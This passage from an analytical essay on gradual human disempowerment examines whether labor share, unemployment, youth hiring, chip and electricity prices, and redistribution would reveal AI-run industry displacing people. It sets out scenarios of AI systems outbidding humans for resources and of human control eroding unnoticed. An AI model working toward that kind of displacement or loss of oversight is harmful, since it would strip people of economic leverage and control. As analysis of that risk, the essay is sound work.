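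The decline has lasted decades, but most of it came after 2000. On the Bureau's figures, the share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, as Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, which is above the 1980s average. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the share ranged from 60% to 65% in the postwar period and began to decline in 2001.

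People were running American industry throughout this period. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the low share largely predate the AI boom and credits them to a decade of ordinary automation, tighter cost control and capital spending. Daco also says the share can keep falling, even below 50%, as long as a limited number of firms capture the gains.

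Much of the latest drop comes from inflation. Labor's share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor costs per unit in the business sector rose 1.4% while prices rose 4.7%, so the share fell by about 3% of its value. If prices had risen only 2.0%, as they did the year before, the same labor costs would have lowered the share by less than 1%. Hours worked rose slightly over the year, so businesses as a whole were not using less human labor. Daco attributes the spring and summer inflation to oil. Such a fall could partly reverse once pay catches up with prices, and it has little to do with who or what makes decisions inside firms.

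### Why some figures show a century of stability

Despite this decline, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes labor's share of American GDP as "remarkably stable at around 60%" for more than a century. Part of the explanation is that the idea is old. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) recalls that Keynes marveled at the stability of labor's share in 1939, and that Nicholas Kaldor made it one of the standard facts about economic growth in 1961. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Kaldor along with the Penn World Table, an academic database of national accounts.

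The Penn World Table series for the United States looks fairly flat, but it starts in 1950, so it can't establish a century of stability by itself. *Resolving the automation paradox* finds that labor's share on this measure fell by an average of 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, or about 6% in all. In a different database, labor's share in eleven other industrialized countries rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. The paper also reports a much larger American fall from 1987 to 2019, which deserves caution. It attributes this figure to the Bureau of Labor Statistics but refers to a chart of Penn World Table data, and the starting value of 67.8% is well above the Bureau's average for the 1980s.

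The two main series also differ in coverage. The Penn World Table measures labor's share of the whole economy. The Bureau's headline series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Government makes a particular difference because labor's share there can hardly fall, whatever happens in private industry. Statisticians value most government output at cost, and much of that cost is pay.

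Measures of labor's share also differ in how they treat the self-employed, because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is profit. The Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. A third measure, from the Commerce Department, counts only what employees receive. On that measure, labor's share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

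| Measure | Whose pay it counts | Compared with | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 63.9% in early 2000, 52.8% in mid-2026 |
| Penn World Table | All workers | GDP | An average fall of 0.1% a year, 1954–2019 |
| Commerce Department | Employees only | Gross domestic income | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |

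The claim that labor's share is stable was reasonable for most of the twentieth century but is hard to defend for the United States now. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend much on that claim, because its premise is that the economy has always needed human workers, and it still needs them when their share is 53%. But anyone who hopes to use the labor share as a warning has to choose a data series first, and the Penn World Table figures up to 2019 would have given little cause for worry.

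### Disputed causes

Economists also disagree about why the share fell. *Resolving the automation paradox* lists five leading explanations: technology, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Grossman and Oberfield observe that studies of such causes, taken together, explain the decline many times over, as if separate studies had attributed half of the fall to imports, two-thirds to machines and nearly all of it to powerful companies. They warn in particular about drawing conclusions from comparisons such as those between industries or regions. An industry that automates may pay out less of its income in wages while the workers it sheds find jobs elsewhere, so its figures are a poor guide to the national share.

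Scheid adds AI to the list, attributing the recent lows at least partly to companies adopting it, which is hard to reconcile with Daco's account. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* rejects technological explanations of workers' slow wage growth and blames policies that strengthened employers. According to the news agency IANS (2026), in *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap*, Barr said in the November speech that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. But he also described how AI could lower labor's share without replacing many people. If a few leading developers captured most of the returns, their owners would grow much richer, and smaller businesses would struggle to get comparable technology.

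In that case AI would have caused the fall while human owners stayed in charge, so we can't tell from a falling labor share who directs the machines, any more than we can from falling pay.

The long dispute could also slow people's response to a real warning. If AI systems started to take over industry and labor's share fell from 53% to 45% in ten years, the decline would be about twice as fast as the average since 2000. Economists could still attribute it to oil prices, weak unions or dominant companies, with respectable evidence for each, because they have not yet agreed on what caused the decline that began around 2001.

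## Employment: what the unemployment rate catches and misses

The visibility reply is most intuitive for employment, because nearly everyone understands what it means to lose a job, while few people follow labor's share of income. If machines took over industry, millions of people would presumably be out of work, and unemployment is one of the most closely watched numbers in the economy. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, which in the American survey generally means anyone who hasn't looked within the past four weeks.

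### Losing a sixth of all jobs at 4% unemployment

In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, early retirement hid most of a large job loss, but unemployment still rose to about 6%. A town with the same starting figures could lose 100 jobs to automation without any rise in unemployment.

| What people do | Employed | Looking | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
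| Before automation | 600 | 25 | 4.0% | 60% |
| All 100 look for new jobs | 500 | 125 | 20.0% | 50% |
| All 100 retire on payouts | 500 | 25 | 4.8% | 50% |
| All 100 retire, and 4 of the original job seekers give up | 500 | 21 | 4.0% | 50% |

In the last row, the town has lost a sixth of its jobs and only half of the adults now work, but the unemployment rate is back where it started.

Even without payouts, firms could cut jobs by leaving posts empty when people retire, so there would be no layoffs to protest. The young people who would have filled those posts might stay in school or live with their parents, and they wouldn't count as unemployed unless they searched for work.

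### The American figures for November 2026

Something similar happened in the United States on a much smaller scale, though not necessarily because of AI. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official figures, shows unemployment falling from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, while the participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. These figures imply that the employment-to-population ratio fell from about 59.7% to 59.3%. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and the same 59.3% of adults had worked, unemployment would have risen to about 5.1%.

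Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The workforce also shrank by about 178,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job have one and employers are running out of people to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak".

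A shortage of workers should push wages up, but hourly pay rose only 3.0% over the year, compared with 3.9% the year before, and prices rose 3.7%. The drop in unemployment therefore probably did not reflect booming demand for workers. It is also poor evidence of automation, because payrolls still grew by about 760,000 over the twelve months and an aging population lowers participation with or without AI.

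### Other published measures

A skeptic can reply that nobody has to rely on the unemployment rate. The same monthly government report includes the employment-to-population ratio, which would fall if people retired early, and the average workweek (34.4 hours in November), which would fall if firms kept all their staff but halved their shifts. The government also publishes job vacancies, which would drop in a hiring freeze.

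This answers the town example well. The November figures imply a surveyed population of about 280 million US adults, so a ten-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio would mean roughly 28 million fewer people at work, which no government could overlook.

The ratio is a weaker signal of small or slow changes, because it also falls when more people reach retirement age. Economists often avoid this problem by looking only at adults aged 25 to 54, whose ratio was near its highest level in decades in the summer of 2026. But that age range leaves out nearly everyone who is just starting a career, the group in which the clearest signs of trouble have appeared.

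### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Counting layoffs seems more direct than tracking the unemployment rate. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This averages about 5,000 a month in a workforce of more than 170 million.

The count includes a job only if the company announced the layoff and named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. Goldman's own model, designed to capture the net effect, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. A full year at that rate would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, even if everyone affected kept looking for work and found none.

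Company announcements are also an unreliable measure of what AI is doing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, the most ever and about 40% of all cuts that month. In October it recorded 1,265. That 97% drop is too large and too fast to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace workers. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and executives choose which explanation to give. By October, companies had attributed more of the year's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

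AI has also created jobs, at least for now. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Like the carpenters in Critch's story, these workers are employed to build an automated industry, and much of their work ends when the buildings are finished. Total employment could therefore look healthiest while companies are installing the machines that later replace people.

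Goldman's industry data are more informative than the announcements. Industries that use AI more have had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. Employment has been weakest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, the bank said the effects were clearly visible but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

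### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) first released in August 2025 and have since updated. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of the job's tasks a language model could speed up, then compare employment in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

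The sample shows no widespread job loss among workers as a whole. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, which puts the exposed jobs 19% below the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

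Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by firing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs over the period. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their work.

This barely shows up in national statistics because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Growth in less exposed jobs also offset most of the decline, so total employment in that age group fell only about 2%.

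### Whether AI caused the gap

Critics have suggested other causes. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘It’s not going away’*), and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blamed a job market in which companies neither hire nor fire much. Interest rates seem a poor explanation. In a separate sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers fell 17.9 percentage points further behind in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows this gap only to 17.8 points. Adjusting for remote work narrows it to about 15, and dropping technology companies makes little difference.

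Education matters more. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only weakly significant. The data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

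Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Their relative position rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, look like a return to normal, but the other 17 need a different explanation.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. Separate government records show a similar pattern by age and industry. The gap is probably real, but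 its national size is uncertain, and the paper doesn't claim that AI caused it.

It may matter more to the skeptic that anyone can look this up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes updated figures based on the payroll records. In April 2026, they showed employment of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinking by 3.8% a year in highly exposed jobs and growing by 2% in the least exposed jobs.

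### Unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of unemployment in March 2026. Its economists ranked occupations by how much of the work people already use Claude to do, giving full automation more weight than assistance. They then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose jobs showed no measurable use. The difference between the two groups has hardly changed since late 2022.

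The test would have detected very large job losses. If the most exposed tenth of all workers had lost their jobs, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%. A doubling from 3% to 6%, comparable to what happened nationally in the recession of 2007 to 2009, should also have been visible.

The study might not detect smaller losses. It can detect a difference of about one percentage point, and a quarter of the American workforce is about 43 million people, so roughly 400,000 of them could have become unemployed without a clear result. That is at least twice the number of layoffs in Goldman's count, so the study could have missed those layoffs even if all of them had hit this group and nobody had found new work.

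The comparison also can't detect damage that spreads evenly. Suppose laid-off analysts take jobs in cafés, and the people who would otherwise have worked there can't find work. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the experienced baristas among them would count as unexposed workers. This would raise unemployment in the comparison group and make AI's effect look smaller than it was.

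Slower hiring doesn't necessarily raise unemployment among exposed workers either, because a graduate looking for a first job has no previous occupation to list, and may stop looking. The Anthropic study therefore also tracked how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Their rate of entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, while older workers saw no such fall. The result is barely statistically significant, but it comes from a different dataset than the payroll records and shows a change in the same direction.

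In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that newer data still showed no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. He didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with a May 2025 warning from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The forecasts could both turn out to be right if the losses came late and quickly, since McCrory's runs to mid-2027 and Amodei's to 2030.

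McCrory argues that people keep their jobs because AI's abilities are uneven. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and complex work still needs someone to direct it and catch mistakes. If that is why unemployment has stayed low, the low rate is good evidence that people are still needed. But it would be little help in predicting how much warning they would get once AI could do the remaining tasks.

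### Pay in exposed jobs

Employers could also respond to AI by paying people less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They classed jobs as highly exposed if they scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's usage index. About 5.8 million people work in these jobs. From 2023 on, their real wages fell a total of about 6.7% behind wages elsewhere. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment, and conclude that firms are holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

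That conclusion is stronger than the estimates support. The central estimate for employment is a relative fall of about 6%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so the data are consistent with large job losses. The study estimates that relative employment fell by about 27% in exposed service jobs and about 41% in exposed jobs in the second-lowest quarter of the pay scale. Effects that big probably reflect a handful of unusual occupations. The same caution applies to the study's most striking wage result, a 24% shortfall among service workers, which Edlich and Slok say rests on a small sample.

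If staff shortages during the pandemic also led restaurants and warehouses to raise pay unusually fast, pay in office jobs would have fallen behind even without AI. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the recovery from the pandemic may have affected their results.

Apollo is an investor, not a neutral source, so it helps to compare its wage result with academic research. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mostly contradicts that result, finding little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay has grown slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, which fits Apollo's account, but starting pay for young workers shows no clear pattern.

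The two studies could both be right. Apollo's exposed group is less than 4% of the workforce, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide all occupations into fifths, so a pay cut in a few occupations might not show up in their averages. Their data also exclude bonuses, overtime and commissions, which employers might cut first. On present evidence, though, the fall in hiring of young workers is better established than any fall in pay. *Study provides 'early evidence'* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that AI could be holding back American wages, but the subtitle of Apollo's study also contains the phrase "early evidence", so the report may not be independent confirmation.

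### How fast employment would follow automation

The visibility reply has had only a mild test so far, because companies have automated little. About a quarter of American workplaces use AI, and in the March study Claude covered only a third of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs. The skeptics have done fairly well in that limited test, since researchers found a change affecting a small part of the workforce within three years of ChatGPT's release, even though the headline figures looked normal. Researchers still disagree about how much of the change is due to AI, which makes it harder for voters to know what to object to.

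When firms cut jobs by hiring less, employment can fall much more slowly than AI takes over decisions. If every firm stopped hiring tomorrow but kept its existing staff until they retired, employment would shrink by 2.5% of its starting level each year, assuming 40-year careers and workers spread evenly across them. The national employment-to-population ratio would fall by about 1.5 points a year, which economists would certainly notice. But software can spread through a company much faster than its staff retire. A retailer's buyers might spend a year checking the orders an AI system recommends, then approve them unread the next year, with no change in payroll. After ten years, three-quarters of the original workforce would still have jobs, even if AI had been making most of the decisions for nine years.

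Competition would probably shorten that delay, because a firm that pays people to approve orders unread could save money by laying them off. If many firms did this at once, experienced workers would lose their jobs and look for new ones, and unemployment would rise sharply. But that would happen only after the firms had discovered that they could run without these workers.

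## Prices: cheap goods beside costly land, energy and chips

Prices might give an earlier warning than jobs. A company can hand decisions to AI without laying anyone off, but running the AI takes chips and electricity, which households also need. If AI-run industry grew large enough, its demand could make some of what people buy expensive well before payrolls shrank.

Automation also pushes prices down. When machines do most of the work of making a shirt or preparing a tax return, competition pulls the price toward the cost of running the machines. In an economy run by AI, prices could fall for things machines can make more of, as in Critch's Production Web story, and rise for things machines need but can't easily make more of, such as land, energy and chips. Those rising prices could turn a relative loss of economic power into an absolute one.

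### How people could be outbid

Suppose a farmer owns an acre beside a power line. A data center developer can earn far more from it than any crop would bring, so the farmer sells. There is now slightly less farmland, and food costs slightly more. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen with energy and raw materials. If AI systems get more value out of a resource than people do, markets will keep moving it away from human uses.

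As people's share of total spending shrinks, companies have less reason to serve them and earn more by supplying other AI-run firms. They may stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think resource-intensive goods could become more expensive first, and only later could necessities become effectively unobtainable for people. Entertainment and machine thinking could stay cheap throughout.

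The earlier example of relative disempowerment shows how people can become richer and still be able to buy less land. People's spending rose from 90 to 150 while the whole economy grew from 100 to 500. Suppose that everyone, human or machine, spends a tenth of their budget on land, and that the amount of land is fixed. Total spending on land rises from 10 to 50, so its price rises fivefold. People's spending on land rises only from 9 to 15, which buys a third as much land as before. The same applies to anything in fixed supply, because the share a buyer can get depends on how much they can spend compared with the other bidders.

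The example leaves out who owns the land. Owners can refuse to sell or get rich by selling, but tenants can't. The example also assumes that AI firms want the same land as people do, but a data center in a desert displaces few tenants.

### What a price index averages away

Governments track the cost of living with a consumer price index, which averages price changes according to how much people spend on each thing. Suppose 70% of spending goes to goods that get 10% cheaper in a year, and 30% goes to energy and housing, which get 15% more expensive. The index changes by

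0.7 × (−10%) + 0.3 × 15% = −2.5%

A household with the opposite budget, 30% on the cheap goods and 70% on energy and housing, sees its prices rise by 7.5%.

Official indexes usually give more weight to households that spend more. If the first household spends $90,000 a year and the second spends $30,000, their combined index shows zero inflation even though one of them is in serious trouble.

This can't continue for long if people keep buying the same things. The table tracks the first household's original purchases, with every price starting at 100.

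| Year | Cheap goods | Energy and housing | Cost of the same purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 115 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 81 | 132 | 96 |
| 5 | 59 | 201 | 102 |
| 10 | 35 | 405 | 146 |

The total falls for two years and then rises, because the expensive items take up a growing share of the budget. The rise is obvious by year 10. This supports the visibility reply, since an average can delay the warning but would not prevent it permanently.

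But people change what they buy as prices change. Suppose the household keeps its total spending constant and split 70/30, buying less energy and housing as their prices rise. If statisticians update the weights every year, the index falls by 2.5% a year and ends the decade 22% lower. By then the household buys nearly three times as many goods as it did at the start, but only a quarter as much energy and living space. Real households would fall somewhere between this case and the fixed basket, because it is hard to cut energy and housing that far.

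### Phones and the memory shortage

People already compete with AI for the memory chips in phones and laptops. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to a December 2026 forecast by the market researcher IDC that Gangwar (2026) describes in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC forecasts that the average phone price will rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. That implies a 50% rise over two years, from about $455 in 2025. IDC also expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones to 953 million. Much of that drop has already happened, since shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were down a record 22%, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

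Phones priced under $200 account for more than the entire expected decline in shipments. Manufacturers shipped 533 million of them in 2025, and IDC expects only 180 million in 2027, a fall of about 353 million. Total phone shipments would fall by only 314 million, so shipments of phones above $200 would grow slightly, though some of those would be models that used to sell for less than $200.

Part of the 50% increase therefore comes from the changing mix of phones. The average can go up even if no individual phone costs more (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average, which is only a guess, the change in mix alone would raise the average price by almost 30%. The rest would come from higher prices for comparable phones, and IDC expects every major brand to charge 10% to 30% more.

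A consumer price index would probably understate the loss to someone who used to buy a $150 phone. Statisticians try to compare similar products over time, so they record a price increase when the same model costs more, but the disappearance of a cheap model is much harder to count. This resembles, on a small scale, the sequence Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which goods become expensive and then hard to find.

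The skeptic can still take some encouragement, because data centers outbid phone makers for an important component and anyone shopping for a phone could see the result. However, the buyers who lost most may have little say over AI companies. IDC expects shipments of iPhones, which are expensive, to fall by just 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. An American voter who always buys an iPhone might notice only a higher price.

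### Whether data centers have raised electricity bills

Data centers used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, but the evidence is divided on whether this raised everyone else's bills. That is because retail electricity prices don't work like memory chip prices. A utility has to recover the cost of power lines and plants it has already built, and it spreads that cost over every kilowatt-hour it sells.

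Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and pays 4 cents to generate each one. Its average cost per kilowatt-hour is 10 cents, with 6 cents for fixed costs and 4 for generation. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours, and the utility has to run more expensive plants, which raises its average generating cost to 4.5 cents. Fixed costs fall to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the average cost falls to 9.5 cents and everyone's bill goes down. But if serving the data center requires new lines and plants costing $300 million a year, the average cost rises to 12 cents.

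Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, conclude that the United States was in the first situation until recently. They estimate that growth in data centers between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6%. Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose places where power is cheap, so the study predicts each state's data center growth from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave it. Data centers need fast connections, and fiber-optic cables mostly follow those highways. After adjusting for population and economic output, the plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices.

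That last assumption is debatable, because highways also attract warehouses and factories. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers were built, although the result passes a statistical test designed for weak predictors. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from electricity companies.

Other researchers find small increases. An MIT working paper on individual utilities from 2010 to 2024 found that data centers raised household prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The effect was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities and absent at cooperatives. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 42 utilities by researchers at Harvard and the University of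 Pennsylvania. They attribute about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to new data centers, and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices. The increases came with centers that rent space to other businesses, and the researchers found no clear increase from centers belonging to the largest technology companies.

Wholesale prices, which utilities and other suppliers pay for power, seem to have risen more. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) model this market in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. EconoTimes reports their estimate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationwide by 2025 and would raise them by 12.3% by 2028. Roughly half of the extra money goes to generators that would have been running anyway. Retail prices can still fall when wholesale prices rise, since spreading the fixed costs can more than offset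 the increase.

Data centers could raise household electricity prices over the next few years. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, model the effect in Texas if developers built all 371 projects they have announced, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Existing demand on the Texas grid ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts. In the main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour during the summer season, and about two-thirds of the increase comes from wholesale prices. Developers often announce more than they build, but in the model even a quarter of the planned demand produces 60% of the wholesale increase.

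The table shows these estimates as monthly bills for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. For the two estimates given as percentages, it uses the July 2026 national average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Study | Place and period | Effect on the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | United States, 2019–2024 | About $12 less |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, reported by Nordqvist | 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | $1.70 more |
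| MIT, reported by EconoTimes | United States, 2010–2024 | About $4 more |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas in 2030 (model) | $16.40 more |

None of these amounts suggests that machines are pricing people out of electricity, though averages can mislead here too. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports a study finding that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

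### Strong demand or lost control

We can infer from a high price for memory chips that demand is strong, but not whether people or AI systems are deciding to buy. A few years ago, cryptocurrency miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find one at a normal price, and nobody took this as a sign that people had lost control of the economy. The companies buying up memory today also have human executives and shareholders, who expect to make money from it. If AI systems placed the same orders on their own initiative, memory and the phones that use it would cost the same.

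People's ability to act on the shortage is more informative than the price. A town can refuse to host a data center, and Watten and colleagues mention that numerous cities and towns have passed moratoriums or resisted projects, while state legislatures have introduced bans. So people can, for now, obstruct the construction of an AI economy, and the minutes of planning meetings show this more clearly than any price index.

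People react much more readily to prices than to labor's share of income. Roughly 70% of Americans oppose data centers near them, and electricity bills became an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. The evidence may not yet justify this reaction. Average electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, and *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, attributes the faster rise in 2025 to a range of regional factors, with growing demand only one of them. Voters could therefore object to AI because of a price increase it mostly didn't cause, though their objection would still help anyone who hopes they will act early.

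Companies can also respond to anger about electricity bills by paying the increases themselves. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised to cover increases in consumer prices tied to its data centers, and more than 300 organizations have joined a White House pledge to protect ratepayers. If they all keep their promises, households will be better off, but their bills will no longer reflect how much electricity AI uses.

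### If supply catches up

New supply would also end the warning from rising prices. In Zhou and colleagues' model, letting developers build gas plants next to the data centers shrinks the price increase for Texas households from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, even though the data centers use just as much power. Prices rise when demand grows faster than supply, so if the two grew together, AI could go from using a twentieth of a country's electricity to most of it without anyone's rates going up.

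Household electricity bills could even rise because AI used less power than planned. In a brief on their study, Watten and colleagues warn that if the expected data centers never arrive, utilities will have to recover the cost of new equipment from fewer sales.

Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If AI-run industry kept growing until it reached hard limits on land or energy, their prices would rise and stay high. But such an industry would already be enormous, and people might no longer be able to scale it back.

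The memory shortage should be a small test of this. IDC expects new factories to serve AI and servers first, with relief for everyone else only in the second half of 2028, and Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts don't expect computer sales to rebound even if AI demand cools. If supply did catch up and a basic phone cost $150 again by 2030, shoppers would reasonably conclude that the problem was over, even if data centers were by then taking three-quarters of the world's memory chips instead of half.

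## Redistribution: whether public payments could keep incomes up while citizens lose leverage

A family that loses its wages can keep its standard of living if the government sends it enough money. If governments did this for nearly everyone, the visibility reply would fail, because its second premise is that nothing cancels out the movements in wages and jobs.

### What it would cost to replace lost wages

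Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. AI then multiplies output by five, and labor's share falls to 10%. Workers now earn 50, so payments of 10 would restore their old income, and 10 is only 2% of the new output. If output merely doubles, workers earn 20 and need another 40, which is 20% of output. The general rule is

payments as a share of output = (old labor share ÷ growth multiple) − new labor share

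| Output | Labor's share | Wages | Payments needed | Payments as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 10 | 2% |
| 500 | 0% | 0 | 60 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 60 | 6% |

In the last row nobody earns anything from work, yet replacing every lost wage takes only 6% of output. The United States already spends about 5% of GDP on Social Security.

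Fast growth could even fund these payments without higher tax rates. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. At the start it collects 24, which it spends on public services. After output has grown fivefold and labor's share has fallen to 10%, the same rates bring in 82.5, easily enough for the old services and payments of 10. If output has only doubled, with labor's share also at 10%, they bring in 33, while services and payments cost 64. The government would have to raise the tax on capital income from 15% to about 32%. Owners would fight that increase publicly, so the government is likely to compensate citizens without a public dispute only if growth is fast.

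The 2% figure also holds only if the remaining wages are spread evenly. Suppose ten of the 100 workers earn all 50 and the other 90 earn nothing. Bringing those 90 back to their old pay of 0.6 each would cost 54, or about 11% of output, which is still affordable but more than five times the 2% figure.

Restoring workers' old income costs far less than preserving their share of the economy. In the fivefold case, payments of 10 would restore their old income, but their share of total income would still fall from 60% to 12%. Keeping their share at 60% would mean an income of 300, which would require payments of 250, half of all output. The smaller payments could therefore prevent absolute disempowerment while doing almost nothing about relative disempowerment.

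### What could stop the payments

A government may struggle to tax AI profits because companies can move them to countries with lower taxes. A finished data center is hard to move, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens might also fall behind rivals that let companies reinvest the money. Governments could agree on a minimum tax, but each would gain by undercutting the others.

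Countries without AI companies would have a harder time, and generous payments in the United States would not help a laid-off call center worker in Manila. Suppose output doubles to 200 in a country that buys all its AI services from abroad. Workers earn 20, local owners earn 80, and 100 goes to foreign AI companies. Replacing the lost wages still takes 40, so the government would now have to take half of what local owners earn unless it can tax the money that leaves the country. Korinek lists disparities in AI capabilities between countries among the main challenges for economic policy.

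Existing taxes and regulations also encourage firms to replace workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Each replacement removes some of the tax revenue that could have supported the worker.

### Proposals for sharing the profits

Governments could pay everyone a basic income, a regular sum that doesn't depend on whether they work. They could also set up a public wealth fund, which owns shares or other assets and can distribute part of the returns. In 2026, American politicians began to argue about taking assets for such a fund from AI companies.

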